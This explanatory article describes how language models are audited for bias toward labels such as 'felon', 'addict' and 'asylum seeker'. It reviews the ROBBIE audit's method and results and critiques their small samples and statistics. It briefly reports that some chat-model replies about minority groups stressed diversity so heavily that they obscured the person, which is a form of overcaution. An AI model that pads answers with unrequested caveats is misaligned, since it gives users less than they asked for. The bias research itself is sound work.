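# Stigmatising labels in language model completions: criminal record, addiction and immigration status

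## What are stigmatising descriptors, and how are completions about them tested?

A stigmatising descriptor is a word or phrase that identifies a person by something many people hold against them, such as "a felon", "a drug addict" or "an asylum seeker". Researchers who test language models for bias insert descriptors into unfinished sentences, have the model complete them, and score how favourably the resulting text portrays the person. The method grew out of work on gender and now covers hundreds of descriptors. In ROBBIE, a large audit that researchers at Meta published in 2023, labels for criminal record, addiction and asylum seeking received the worst scores for most of the models.

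### How a model completes a sentence

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Take an invented prompt: "The asylum seeker was known for". A model might give "his" a probability of 30 per cent, "her" 20 per cent, "fleeing" 3 per cent, and so on through tens of thousands of candidates. The program picks one, adds it to the prompt and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The probability of a whole completion, meaning the text that the model adds to the prompt, is a product of these steps:

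P(w₁ … wₙ | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

If "courage" has a probability of 5 per cent after "his", the probability that a completion begins "his courage" is 0.30 × 0.05, or 1.5 per cent. About fifteen in a thousand runs should begin that way.

Runs differ because the program usually picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt gives nearly the same completion each time. At ordinary settings, one model may produce "his courage and his cooking" on one run and "causing trouble at the hostel" on the next. Because a single completion is weak evidence about a model, auditors collect many to estimate how often each sort of text comes up.

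The probabilities come from training, in which developers first adjust a model until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. A model with only this training is a base model, and it continues the asylum seeker sentence the way such sentences tend to continue in text like its training data. Most people use chat models, which developers have trained further to answer users and avoid harmful output. A chat model receives the same words as a user's message, and its reply may be a completion of the sentence, a request for more detail, a refusal, or a remark about stereotypes.

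That further training can itself affect how people are described. In *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Sun and colleagues (2024) had a publicly available model continue sentences about the occupations of people of different gender, sexuality, religion and race, and write stories about people in various jobs. Human annotators judged the more than 10,000 completions. The researchers found bias, especially on gender and sexuality. They also found too much caution, which a count of hostile words would have missed. Replies about minority groups stressed diversity and equity so heavily that they obscured the person's other characteristics.

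### The steps of a completion audit

An audit starts with a list of descriptors. Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022) compiled 594 of them for the HolisticBias dataset, presented in *I'm sorry to hear that*. The descriptors cover 13 axes, including age, disability, religion, nationality and socioeconomic status. They wrote a first list themselves, extended it with software that finds related words, and then asked more than two dozen contributors, including members of the groups described, for corrections and additions. They kept terms that members of those groups dislike, such as "handicapped", because users type such words and training data contain them. They left out outright slurs, which a simple blocklist can catch. They also added nonce descriptors, meaningless words that serve as a neutral baseline.

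Each descriptor then goes into a template, a fixed sentence with a slot. Smith and colleagues combined their descriptors with 30 nouns ("woman", "grandpa", "veteran") and 26 templates, which gave about 460,000 sentences. Their templates are lines of conversation, such as "Hi! I'm" followed by a description, to which the model replies. Other audits have the model continue an unfinished sentence about a third person, such as "[person] was known for". The format affects how to interpret a rude completion, because a reply insults the user who gave the description, while a continuation describes a fictional person.

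Auditors next generate a large number of replies. Smith and colleagues generated at least 240,000 from each of two early dialogue models, DialoGPT and BlenderBot 2.0. That is too much text to read by hand, so auditors use a classifier, a second program that sorts texts into categories. The classifier in this study estimated how well each reply fitted 217 styles, including "Empathetic", "Solemn" and "Sarcastic".

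Audits of stigmatising labels more often use two simpler measures, regard and toxicity. Regard is how well or badly a text makes the person it describes look, and a classifier rates it as positive, neutral or negative. Toxicity is how insulting, hateful or threatening a text is. A text can show low regard without being toxic. For example, "was known for stealing from his neighbours" makes the man look bad but contains no abuse.

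Finally, the auditor compares the share of negative completions for each descriptor. Suppose a classifier marks 40 of 100 completions about "an asylum seeker" as negative, and 10 of 100 about "a librarian". Because the templates were the same, the auditor attributes the gap to the descriptor.

Smith and colleagues define bias as any difference in a model's behaviour between descriptors, and they say that whether a difference is harmful has to be decided for each use. They see no good reason for a reply to become more solemn when "bearded" replaces "petite", but a more sympathetic reply to someone who is "underprivileged" than to someone who is "privileged" may be reasonable. Sympathy can also be misplaced, as when a user introduced herself as a woman who is hard of hearing and BlenderBot 2.0 replied that it was sorry to hear that. The paper takes its title from this reply.

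### What stigma means

In *Stigma* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman described a stigma as a "deeply discrediting" attribute that reduces its bearer in other people's minds to a tainted person. He sorted stigmas into physical deformities, blemishes of individual character, and what he called the tribal stigma of race, nation and religion. People infer a blemish of character from a known record, and his examples include imprisonment and addiction. Tribal stigma passes down through families and attaches to all their members. "Felon" and "addict" therefore refer to blemishes of character. "Asylum seeker" falls mainly under tribal stigma, since it marks a person as coming from another nation, though it also refers to something the person did.

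Goffman also noted that people tend to infer a wide range of further failings from the original one, so someone who learns of a prison sentence may also assume laziness or deceit. He distinguished people whose stigma is already known or evident from people who can still hide it. Most people with a criminal record, a past addiction or a pending asylum claim can choose whom they tell. A prompt template removes that choice, because the descriptor is nearly all the information it gives about the person.

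Goffman warned that stigma is really a relationship between an attribute and a stereotype, and later writers often lost sight of the warning. Link and Phelan (2001), in *Conceptualizing Stigma*, rebuilt the definition around it. For them stigma exists when several things happen together:

- people pick out a human difference and label it;
- dominant beliefs tie the label to undesirable characteristics;
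- the label separates "us" from "them";
- the labelled people lose status and suffer discrimination.

Stigma depends on power. *On Stigma and its Public Health Implications*, a companion paper by the same two sociologists, gives the hypothetical example of psychiatric patients who call some of their clinicians "pill pushers", think them cold and arrogant, and avoid them. The patients label, stereotype and shun these clinicians, but the clinicians do not become a stigmatised group, because the patients have no control over their jobs, housing or reputation.

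Link and Phelan prefer the word "label" to "attribute" because somebody has to affix a label, and because the word doesn't imply that the label is accurate, as with women labelled witches. They also describe a 1987 experiment that resembles a completion audit with human subjects. Respondents read a description of a person, who was called a former mental patient in half the cases and a former back-pain patient in the rest. By connecting the person to a stereotype, the mental patient label led respondents who believed that mental patients are dangerous to reject that person. The same belief made no difference when the person was called a former back-pain patient.

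Completion audits follow the same logic, but they cover only part of what Link and Phelan mean by stigma. The auditor puts a label in the prompt, and the model may complete it with a stereotype. Loss of status and discrimination require people or institutions to act on such text.

### Felon, addict and asylum seeker

The three labels differ in what they say by definition, which is their entailed content, as opposed to what people merely associate with them.

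A felon is someone whom a court has convicted of a felony. The term is chiefly American (England and Wales abolished the category in 1967), and in the United States a felony is a serious crime, generally one that carries a possible sentence of more than one year in prison. Felonies include murder, many kinds of fraud and, in many states, possession of certain drugs, so the word "felon" does not identify the offence. It also does not indicate when the conviction happened, and people still use it for someone who completed a sentence thirty years ago. "A person with a criminal record" is broader, since it includes people convicted of minor offences.

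"Addict" is an everyday word for someone who is dependent on a drug and cannot easily stop using it. It is not a legal status or a current diagnosis. Clinicians diagnose a substance use disorder, for which the standard American manual lists eleven criteria, such as craving and failed attempts to cut down. A patient who meets two within a year has a mild form. In *Stigma*, an article on substance use, Zwick, Appleseth and Arndt (2020) count "addict" among the words that keep the stigma alive and recommend the person-first term "person with a substance use disorder". They also reject the idea that patients who are stable on methadone are addicted to it, although many people would call them addicts. The label entails a harmful pattern of drug use. People also associate it with theft, violence and dishonesty, but these are not part of its meaning.

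An asylum seeker is someone who has asked a state for protection as a refugee and is waiting for a decision. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee is a person outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution there because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group, and who cannot or, because of that fear, will not rely on that country's protection. A person can be called an asylum seeker until an official accepts their claim and a refugee afterwards, even if they met the definition from the day they arrived. Some asylum seekers turn out not to meet it.

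An undocumented migrant lives in a country without legal permission, for instance after crossing a border unseen or overstaying a visa. Asylum seekers can fall into this category before they apply or after their claim fails, since many enter without papers and some stay after a final refusal. While the claim is pending, however, they are generally allowed to remain. Unlike "felon", then, "asylum seeker" means that someone has requested protection, not that they have committed an offence.

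### The list of 93 stigmas

Bias tests need some way to choose among the many conditions that people stigmatise. Several have turned to a catalogue from 2018, when Pachankis, Hatzenbuehler and colleagues, in *The Burden of Stigma on Health and Well-Being*, classified 93 stigmas found in the United States; Link and Phelan were among the co-authors. The catalogue places each stigma on six dimensions from a 1984 book by the psychologist Edward Jones and others. Pachankis and Wang, in *The Conceptualizations, Causes, and Consequences of Stigma*, define them as follows:

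- concealability: how visible the stigma is to others;
- course: how far it persists over time;
- disruptiveness: how much it interferes with smooth social contact;
- aesthetics: its potential to evoke disgust;
- origin: how far people believe that the person could have controlled its onset;
- peril: how far it seems to pose a threat or a risk of contagion.

Both experts and members of the public wanted more distance from people whose stigma they saw as disruptive, dangerous, unappealing and controllable at onset. The 2018 study also grouped the stigmas into five clusters. Substance use falls in the "threatening" cluster, which has high peril, high controllability and low aesthetic appeal. People with stigmas in that cluster reported more frequent discrimination and worse health than most others.

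A criminal record shares much of that profile under the same definitions. It is invisible until somebody runs a check, and it can last for life. Most people see the crime as the offender's choice, and the record makes the person seem dangerous even if the offence involved no danger.

Immigration status is harder to classify. Pachankis and Wang treat it as a tribal stigma in Goffman's sense, but stress that its features vary by group. Americans see Latino, South Asian and Middle Eastern people as having a visible and lasting stigma, but as posing little danger and not being responsible for their status. They see Muslims as more dangerous, less visibly marked and more responsible. Asylum seekers can belong to any of these groups, and the public argues over whether they are responsible for their status because they chose to come, or not responsible because they fled. The answer affects how others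 respond to them. Pachankis and Wang report that stigmas that seem uncontrollable tend to draw pity and help, while those that seem controllable draw hostility and avoidance.

*Identifying Features Associated with Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Language Models* (Gueorguieva and Caliskan, 2025) examines whether the six features are associated with bias in model output. *SDARE-Bench* (2026) uses the same 93 categories to test how models detect and respond to stigma in conversations, which is a different task from completing a sentence.

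## Which audit ranked these labels as the most marginalised groups, and how?

This ranking comes from *ROBBIE* (short for "robust bias evaluation"), an audit that ten researchers at Meta published in November 2023 (Esiobu, Tan and colleagues, 2023). They had 16 language models continue sentences about hundreds of kinds of people and compared how often the continuations were negative. The models were GPT-2, OPT, BlenderBot 3, BLOOM and the first LLaMa. Newer systems have since replaced them all, so the results describe an early generation of models.

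### The list of descriptors

The audit's longest list of terms for people came from HolisticBias, a dataset Smith and colleagues had presented the year before. Three of its five authors also worked on the audit. Smith and colleagues meant it to be a "living" dataset that outsiders could extend, because the words people use for themselves and others keep changing. Meta released the terms openly and asked for further contributions in Meta AI's *Measure fairness and mitigate AI bias*. The list began with 594 descriptors and had grown by the time of the audit. Esiobu and colleagues mention only "700+" terms, but the percentages in their results correspond to exactly 774.

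Most of the 13 axes have an obvious theme, such as age, religion or nationality, but "characteristics" does not. It includes "a felon", "an addict" and "an asylum seeker" along with many descriptors that carry little or no stigma, such as those about military service ("in the Army", "in the Navy"), family ("with no children", "with one boy"), work ("laid-off", "half-timer") and place of birth ("US-born"). It has 127 descriptors, about a sixth of the list, which makes it the second-longest axis, after body type.

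Smith and colleagues had already found large differences within the characteristics axis. They calculated GPT-2's perplexity for sentences of the form "I love" followed by a group of people. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model. On this axis, 78 per cent of the pairs of descriptors differed significantly in perplexity, more than on any other. Sentences about people in the military were among the most probable, and sentences about asylum-seeking people were among the least. This is weak evidence of hostility, however, because an uncommon phrase is improbable in almost any sentence. "US-born", which carries little stigma, was also among the least probable descriptors.

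### From descriptors to prompts

Esiobu and colleagues took the sentence templates for their descriptors from Regard, a small dataset that Emily Sheng and colleagues published in 2019. Regard has 60 prompts, ten each about a man, a woman, a Black person, a White person, a gay person and a straight person, such as "The woman worked as" and "The gay person was known for". Esiobu and colleagues replaced these six subjects with phrases from HolisticBias to create HolisticBiasR, which contains 214,460 prompts, such as "The Catholic grandmother worked as".

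Most of the phrases pair an adjective with a noun, as in "disabled parent", so a single adjective appears in a few hundred prompts once it is combined with every noun and template. "Felon" and "addict" are nouns that can fill the slot alone, so they appear in far fewer prompts than "with a criminal background".

The models continued each prompt for 30 tokens, roughly a sentence or two. An automatic classifier then checked whether the text showed negative regard for the person. The templates are neutral, because "worked as" can lead to "a nurse" or to "a drug dealer". Any difference in results between two descriptors in the same templates therefore comes from the descriptor, the model's response to it, or the classifier.

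### The models and their settings

The 16 models had between 124 million and 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI made GPT-2, an international research project made BLOOM, and Meta made the other three model families.

None of the models had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards answers that people rate highly. Esiobu and colleagues excluded models with this training because they wanted to see the biases a model acquires beforehand, and they thought it unclear whether the training removes biases or merely hides them. They noted that it can reduce toxic output dramatically, as it had for the chat version of Llama 2. They described the models they tested as base models, but BlenderBot 3 doesn't quite fit, since it was Meta's conversational system and two of its three sizes were versions of OPT with further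 training.

The audit also used different sampling settings for different model families. GPT-2 and BLOOM ran at a temperature of 0.7 and drew each token from the 40 most likely candidates. OPT and BlenderBot 3 ran at a temperature of 1.0 and drew each token from the smallest set of candidates whose probabilities add up to 90 per cent, which produces more varied text. LLaMa ran under both settings, which is why 16 models gave 17 sets of results.

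With the same LLaMa model and prompts, the share of HolisticBiasR completions with negative regard rose from 17.7 per cent under the first settings to 23.4 per cent under the second. Different settings may also explain part of the gap between OPT, whose rates were above 30 per cent, and GPT-2, whose rates were below 19 per cent.

### How the audit measures bias

The basic quantity is the negative rate of a descriptor, which Esiobu and colleagues write as PrNeg. For a descriptor s with K prompts, it is

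PrNeg(s) = (ŷ₁ + ŷ₂ + … + ŷ_K) / K

where ŷ is 1 if the classifier marks a completion as negative and 0 if it does not.

They compare the negative rate with the background rate, B, which is the share of negative completions across all prompts in a dataset. They treat B as the highest acceptable rate for any group. This is looser than requiring equal rates for every group, because a model is not penalised for describing one group unusually well. Each model also has its own background rate, so a model that writes unpleasantly about everybody has a more lenient threshold than one that rarely does.

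A rate from a limited number of completions is uncertain, and the audit estimates the uncertainty with a method called the bootstrap. From the K results for a descriptor, the program draws K at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some results turn up twice and others not at all. It calculates the negative rate of this new sample and repeats the procedure 10,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the 10,000 rates form the confidence interval. The BiasScore then uses the upper end of that interval:

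BiasScore = 100 × (descriptors whose upper end lies above B) / (all descriptors)

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that the background rate is 20 per cent and that each of three descriptors has 200 completions.

- The first has 20 negative completions, a rate of 10 per cent, with an interval of about 6 to 14. The whole interval is below the background rate, so this descriptor does not count.
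- The second has 50, a rate of 25 per cent, with an interval of about 19 to 31. It counts.
- The third has 34, a rate of 17 per cent, with an interval of about 12 to 22. It also counts, although its observed rate is below the background rate, because the data do not rule out a true rate above 20 per cent.

The BiasScore is two out of three, or 67. The score gives the share of groups for which the audit could not show that the negative rate is acceptable, so it does not mean that the model treats two thirds of the groups worse than average. Esiobu and colleagues in one place define the score as the share of groups above the background rate, but their published figures use the upper end of the interval.

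A word can easily count towards a model's BiasScore, even if it is made up and names no real group. HolisticBiasR includes eight such nonce descriptors, among them "blicket" and "fitch". Two of them counted towards the BiasScore of the largest GPT-2, and seven towards that of the smallest OPT. Over the full list of descriptors, BiasScores ranged from 57 for the smallest BlenderBot 3 to 84.5 for the largest OPT.

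The "most marginalized group" is calculated separately from the BiasScore. For each descriptor, the program takes the median of the 10,000 bootstrap rates, and the descriptor with the highest median is labelled the most marginalized for that model and dataset. Esiobu and colleagues recommend tracking the maximum as well as the BiasScore, because a model can have a low BiasScore and still produce very negative text about a single group. But some descriptor always has the highest median, even if the model produces little negative text about any group. "Marginalized" here describes a descriptor's rank in the model's output, and the audit did not measure how society treats these groups.

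### The descriptors with the highest negative rates

The table shows Esiobu and colleagues' results for HolisticBiasR. The third column covers all 774 descriptors, and the fourth covers only the characteristics axis.

| Model | Background rate | Top descriptor overall | Top descriptor on the characteristics axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 18.5% | an addict | an addict |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 18.3% | a felon | a felon |
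| GPT-2, 355 million | 18.2% | a drug addict | a drug addict |
| GPT-2, 124 million | 16.8% | a drug addict | a drug addict |
| OPT, 175 billion | 33.7% | an asylum seeker | an asylum seeker |
| OPT, 30 billion | 32.6% | a drug addict | a drug addict |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 30.1% | a felon | a felon |
| BlenderBot 3, 175 billion | 29.7% | a Jew | an asylum seeker |
| BlenderBot 3, 30 billion | 31.9% | a drug addict | a drug addict |
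| BlenderBot 3, 3 billion | 11.6% | a Satanist | a criminal |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 18.5% | with a criminal background | with a criminal background |
| BLOOM, 3 billion | 16.6% | a drug addict | a drug addict |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 14.0% | a felon | a criminal |
| BLOOM, 1.1 billion | 12.7% | a drug addict | a drug addict |
| BLOOM, 559 million | 16.2% | an addict | an addict |
| LLaMa, 7 billion (temperature 0.7) | 17.7% | an asylum seeker | an asylum seeker |
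| LLaMa, 7 billion (temperature 1.0) | 23.4% | an Ashkenazi Jew | drug-abusing |

In 14 of the 17 runs, the top descriptor overall concerns addiction (eight runs), a criminal record (four) or asylum (two). In the other three, it is religious. The pattern holds across models from three developers, model sizes that vary more than a thousandfold, and both arrangements of the settings. However, the rates are uncertain. For example, the interval for "an addict" in the largest GPT-2 model is 50 to 100 per cent.

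On the characteristics axis alone, a label for addiction, crime or asylum has the highest rate in every run. Addiction labels lead in nine runs, crime labels in five and asylum labels in three. These include the three runs where a religious descriptor led the full list. For BLOOM with 1.7 billion parameters, "a felon" led the full list but "a criminal" led the characteristics axis, even though both labels are on that axis. The two have the same published interval, so they were probably tied or nearly so.

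For the largest GPT-2, the characteristics axis had a BiasScore of 66.9, almost the same as the 66.8 for the full list. The axes for disability and political ideologies scored 92 and 96, and the one for age only 32. The characteristics axis combines a few descriptors that have very high negative rates with descriptors for soldiers, parents and the native-born. Because the BiasScore counts each descriptor once, however far it exceeds the threshold, the axis score alone does not show how high the negative rates are for felons and addicts.

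The top descriptors on some other axes also have negative connotations. "Hideous" ranked first for body type in 13 of the 17 runs, and "extremist" ranked first for political ideologies in 16. "Poor" or "living in poverty" ranked first for socioeconomic class in most runs.

Esiobu and colleagues paid little attention to the result for addicts, felons and asylum seekers. They report it in an appendix, and their comments on the list of most marginalised groups single out Latino people and gay people, who led in two of the other datasets. Their twelve-column overview of the demographic categories in each dataset has no column for "characteristics". They look more closely at race in the main text and add similar lists for gender, religion and sexual orientation in the appendix.

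### Why the other datasets point to different groups

The audit used six datasets, but one of them, RealToxicityPrompts, does not label prompts by group, so it cannot produce a ranking. The group ranked first differs across almost all of the other five. The last column of the table below shows the number of runs out of 17.

| Dataset | Origin of the prompts | Groups compared | Top groups |
|---|---|---|---|
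| Regard | templates | 6 | gay people (17) |
| AdvPromptSet | mainly online comments | 24 | Muslims (9), Jews (3), people with "other" disabilities (3), others (2) |
| ToxiGen, version 2 | text that GPT-3 generated | 14 | Latinos (8), Mexicans (8), people with mental disabilities (1) |
| BOLD | Wikipedia | 25 | religions (10), political ideologies (7) |
| HolisticBiasR | templates | 774 | addiction (8), criminal record (4), religion (3), asylum (2) |

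Much of the disagreement comes from which groups each dataset includes. Regard, AdvPromptSet, ToxiGen and BOLD together cover gender, race, religion, nationality, disability, sexual orientation, occupation and politics. None has a category for criminal record, addiction or asylum seeking, so an audit that uses only these datasets cannot rank these labels as the most marginalised.

Regard and HolisticBiasR offer the fairest comparison because they use the same templates and classifier and differ mainly in whom the prompts describe. Regard covered six kinds of person, and the gay person received the worst regard from every model. HolisticBiasR covered 774 descriptors, and no label for sexual orientation ranked worst in any run. For the largest GPT-2, the rate of negative regard for gay people barely changed, with an interval of 31 to 38 per cent for the gay person in Regard and 31 to 43 per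 cent for "homosexual" in HolisticBiasR. The ranking changed because the longer list included an addict, whose rate was higher.

The nationality axis of HolisticBiasR also fits the ToxiGen result for Latinos and Mexicans. Among nationalities alone, a Mexican, Chicano or Guatemalan descriptor came first in 14 of the 17 runs. The religion results match less well. Muslims led AdvPromptSet in nine runs, but a Muslim descriptor led the religion axis of HolisticBiasR only once, for the largest OPT model. A Satanist, Jewish or atheist descriptor came first more often.

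The lists of groups are therefore only part of the explanation. The datasets also differ in what they score, with Regard and HolisticBiasR measuring negative regard and AdvPromptSet, ToxiGen and BOLD measuring toxicity. The kind of text matters too, because every AdvPromptSet prompt contains a term from lists of words associated with toxicity and bias, so the model often has to continue text that is already heated.

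*BOLD Dataset and Metrics for Measuring Biases in Open-Ended Language Generation*, by Dhamala, Sun and colleagues, presented 23,679 prompts in five domains, and the audit used nearly all of them. Prompts such as "An animator is an artist who" seldom lead to abuse, and no model in the audit gave toxic completions to more than 1.2 per cent of the BOLD prompts. Each model still has a most marginalised group on BOLD. For the largest GPT-2 it was Islam, with an interval of 1 to 11 per cent, whereas on HolisticBiasR the same model's completions were negative 18.5 per cent of the time for the average prompt. Being ranked the most marginalised group therefore does not show whether a group's negative rate is 5 per cent or 75.

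Esiobu and colleagues also combine the five BiasScores into an overall score for each model, weighted by the number of groups in each dataset. HolisticBiasR supplies 774 of the 843 groups, so the overall score stays close to the HolisticBiasR score. The largest GPT-2 scores 66.8 on HolisticBiasR and 75 on AdvPromptSet, and its overall score is 67.3.

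## How far does the ranking depend on small samples and on picking the highest score?

Sixteen of the 17 top descriptors in the audit appear to be based on ten completions or fewer, so chance strongly affects which label ranks first. The high negative rates for crime and drug labels as a group are more reliable, because some of those labels have hundreds of completions.

### How many completions each label had

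The number of completions can be inferred from the intervals that Esiobu and colleagues published. With ten completions, the rate must be a multiple of 10 per cent, both in the original sample and in every bootstrap resample. Every interval for "a drug addict" begins and ends on such a multiple. For example, the interval is 40 to 100 per cent in the two smallest GPT-2 models and 30 to 90 per cent in BLOOM with 3 billion parameters. Bootstrapping ten completions, seven of them negative, gives an interval of 40 to 100 per cent. For "with a criminal background" in the largest BLOOM model, the interval runs from 56.25 to 68.12 per cent. These limits correspond to 180 and 218 completions out of 320 and could not come from a sample of ten.

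The dataset's design supports this inference. Regard has ten templates. "A felon" fills the slot alone, so it gets ten prompts, while "with a criminal background" gets ten for each noun it is attached to. Smith and colleagues list 30 nouns, and *Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2023), a later extension of the dataset, gives the same number. Thirty nouns would make 300 prompts, but the ends of the intervals don't match whole numbers out of 300, so the audit probably used a version of the list with 32 nouns.

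The dataset's total of 214,460 prompts also fits. Ten templates would give 214,510 prompts if 667 of the 774 descriptors took 32 nouns each and the other 107 stood alone. The split is approximate because a few descriptors, such as "Latina", go only with nouns of one gender.

Intervals for the largest OPT model move in steps of 12.5 points for standalone labels and of 1/256 for the others, which suggests eight templates instead of ten. A few intervals are also wider than a plain bootstrap of ten results can produce, such as 10 to 90 per cent for "a Protestant" in LLaMa, so some detail of the procedure must differ from the published description.

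By this count, about one in seven descriptors had ten completions or fewer, but the top-ranked descriptor came from this group in every run except the largest BLOOM model's.

### The highest of many uncertain scores

Small samples do particular damage when an auditor reports only the maximum. Suppose that 100 descriptors each have a true negative rate of 40 per cent, and that the auditor collects ten completions for each. The probability that a given descriptor shows eight or more negative completions is

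q = 45 × 0.4⁸ × 0.6² + 10 × 0.4⁹ × 0.6 + 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0123

where 45 and 10 are the numbers of ways in which eight or nine of the ten can be negative. The probability that at least one of the 100 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0123)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.71

In about seven audits out of ten, the group ranked most marginalised would have a measured rate of 80 per cent or more, although no group has a true rate above 40 per cent. With 320 completions for each descriptor, the chance of such a result is almost zero, and the highest of the 100 rates would typically be about 47 per cent.

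The confidence interval doesn't correct the error. Eight negative completions out of ten give an interval of 50 to 100 per cent, which excludes the true rate of 40 per cent. A 95 per cent interval is meant for a descriptor chosen in advance, but the auditor chose this one because its rate came out high. Statisticians call the resulting overestimate the winner's curse.

At the higher temperature, LLaMa's top-ranked label was "an Ashkenazi Jew", with an interval of 30 to 90 per cent, ahead of "drug-abusing", with 52.8 to 65.0 per cent. The first interval matches six negative completions out of ten, and the second about 188 out of 320, or 59 per cent. One more harmless completion about the Ashkenazi Jew would have reversed the order. The background rate in this run was 23.4 per cent. If 100 standalone labels all had that rate, at least one would reach six out of ten about 76 per cent of the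 time. The result is therefore no evidence that LLaMa's completions are more negative than average for Ashkenazi Jews.

The same calculation weakens one of the results for asylum seekers. In the largest OPT, "an asylum seeker" ranked first, with an interval that matches six negative completions out of eight, against a background rate of 33.7 per cent. Among 100 labels with that average rate, at least one would do as badly about 88 per cent of the time. The calculation does not weaken the result for "an addict" in the largest GPT-2. The interval there matches eight negative completions out of ten, against a background rate of 18.5 per cent, and the corresponding chance is below 1 per cent.

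Chance also doesn't explain why similar labels keep ranking first. "A drug addict" ranked first in six of 17 runs. If all 107 standalone labels were equally likely to rank first, the probability that any one of them would do so in six or more runs would be about one in a million. The true rate for "a drug addict" must therefore be well above that of most other labels, but the audit can't establish the order among the worst-treated labels.

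The race axis shows how much the small samples distort that order. In 16 of the 17 runs, the top descriptor was "a person of color", "a man of color" or "a woman of color". These phrases already contain a noun, so each had about ten completions, while "Black" and "Latino" had hundreds. Which of the three phrases ranked first varied from model to model, and in six runs the interval for the top phrase began at zero. The phrases may have ranked first because their scores were the most variable, rather than because the models are especially hostile to people of colour described in this way.

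Small samples also produce ties, because ten completions allow only eleven possible rates. In the invented example with 100 descriptors, two or more share first place in slightly over half of all audits. "A felon" and "a criminal" probably tie in BLOOM with 1.7 billion parameters, where both labels have an interval of 40 to 100 per cent, which matches seven negative completions out of ten.

### How the BiasScore treats missing evidence

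The BiasScore counts a descriptor if the upper end of its interval is above the background rate, so an inconclusive result counts against the model. With ten completions and a background rate of 18.5 per cent, one negative completion is enough for a descriptor to count, because the interval then runs from 0 to 30 per cent. The table gives the approximate probability that a descriptor counts towards the score.

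| True negative rate | With 10 completions | With 320 completions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | practically 0 |
| 10% | 65% | under 1% |
| 15% | 80% | 59% |
| 18.5% (the background rate) | 87% | 97% |

A descriptor with a true rate of 5 per cent, far better than average, therefore has a 40 per cent chance of counting as a sign of bias if it has only ten completions. Small samples can also hide a problem. A descriptor with a true rate of 30 per cent has about a 3 per cent chance of producing no negative completions in ten, and so of not counting as a sign of bias.

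A descriptor with ten harmless completions passes only because the bootstrap handles uniform results badly. Every resample is also harmless, so the interval has zero width. A standard exact method would give an interval of 0 to 31 per cent for the rate of harmful completions. Under that method, no descriptor with ten completions could pass at this background rate, and one with only harmless completions would need at least 19 of them.

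An experiment in the audit itself illustrates the effect. Esiobu and colleagues applied self-debiasing, which makes a model less likely to use words it would produce when prompted to be offensive, to the largest BlenderBot 3. The technique was slow, so they ran it on a random 10 per cent of the prompts, which left about 32 completions for a typical descriptor and about one for a standalone label. After self-debiasing, the most marginalised group was "a Mormon", with an interval of 100 to 100 per cent, which is what a single negative completion would produce.

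In the same experiment, the BiasScore rose from 79.2 to 94.8, while the overall negative rate rose only from 29.7 to 33.0 per cent. The smaller sample would have raised the score in any case, although the researchers took the increase to mean that the altered model penalised other groups. At a background rate of 33 per cent, a descriptor with 320 completions passes if its observed rate is no more than about 28 per cent. With 32 completions, the rate must be no more than about 16 per cent.

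In the main runs, most descriptors had about 320 completions, so small samples account for only part of the overall BiasScores. The rule for counting a descriptor has more influence on these scores, because even a descriptor with many completions counts once its observed rate reaches about 15 per cent.

### Comparison with meaningless words

The nonce descriptors are a more reliable test of whether any labels really have high rates. They combine with nouns the way adjectives do, so each has about 320 completions in most models.

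Two labels for crime and drug use can be compared with them on equal terms:

- In the largest BLOOM, "with a criminal background" has an interval of 56.2 to 68.1 per cent. The worst nonce word, "doff", has 12.2 to 21.6.
- In LLaMa at the higher temperature, "drug-abusing" has 52.8 to 65.0 per cent. The worst nonce word, "tannin", has 15.9 to 26.3.

These two labels drew far more negative completions than a meaningless (nonce) word in the same sentences, with gaps of about 45 and 38 points. Both labels were picked for having the highest rates on their axis, but with 320 completions, picking the highest of 774 scores should add no more than about 9 points, far less than either gap. The nonce words were also the highest-scoring of their eight, which slightly narrows the gaps.

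The standalone labels "an addict" and "a felon" probably did too. In the largest GPT-2, the interval for "an addict" starts at 50 per cent, well above the 21.9 per cent where the interval for "blicket" ends. However, the exact size of such gaps is unknown.

The evidence on asylum seekers is weaker. Esiobu and colleagues print an interval only for the top descriptor on each axis, and no well-sampled label for asylum seekers was top of the characteristics axis in any run. In LLaMa at the lower temperature, "an asylum seeker" has an interval of 50 to 100 per cent, far above the 8.1 to 16.6 of the worst nonce word. In the largest OPT, its interval of 37.5 to 100 per cent overlaps with the 27.0 to 40.2 of the nonce word "blicket".

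The score for "an asylum seeker" was also unstable across LLaMa's two runs. At the lower temperature, its interval matches eight negative completions out of ten. At the higher temperature, "drug-abusing" led the characteristics axis with about 59 per cent, so "an asylum seeker" had at most five out of ten, even though the model's completions were more negative overall in that run. Five and eight out of ten are compatible with the same true rate, so the settings may not explain any of the difference.

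### Equal samples

The simplest remedy is to collect the same number of completions for each descriptor. An auditor could prompt the model 32 times with each of the ten sentences about a felon, which would give 320 completions and narrow the margin of error from about 30 percentage points to about 5. The completions would still come from only ten sentences, so an auditor who wants to know how the model describes felons in general would learn more from new templates than from more completions of the same ten.

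This weakness also affects labels with many nouns, but less severely. Their 320 completions come from the same ten templates, and completions of a template such as "was known for" may resemble one another whatever the noun. The bootstrap treats all 320 as independent, so even the narrow intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) argues that researchers should treat evaluations of language models as experiments and report how precise their results are. To detect a true difference of one percentage point between two labels with rates near 60 per cent, an auditor would need roughly 38,000 completions of each. A ranking that depends on such a small difference is of little use, and it would be better to report the two labels as tied.

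### Lower bounds and shrinkage

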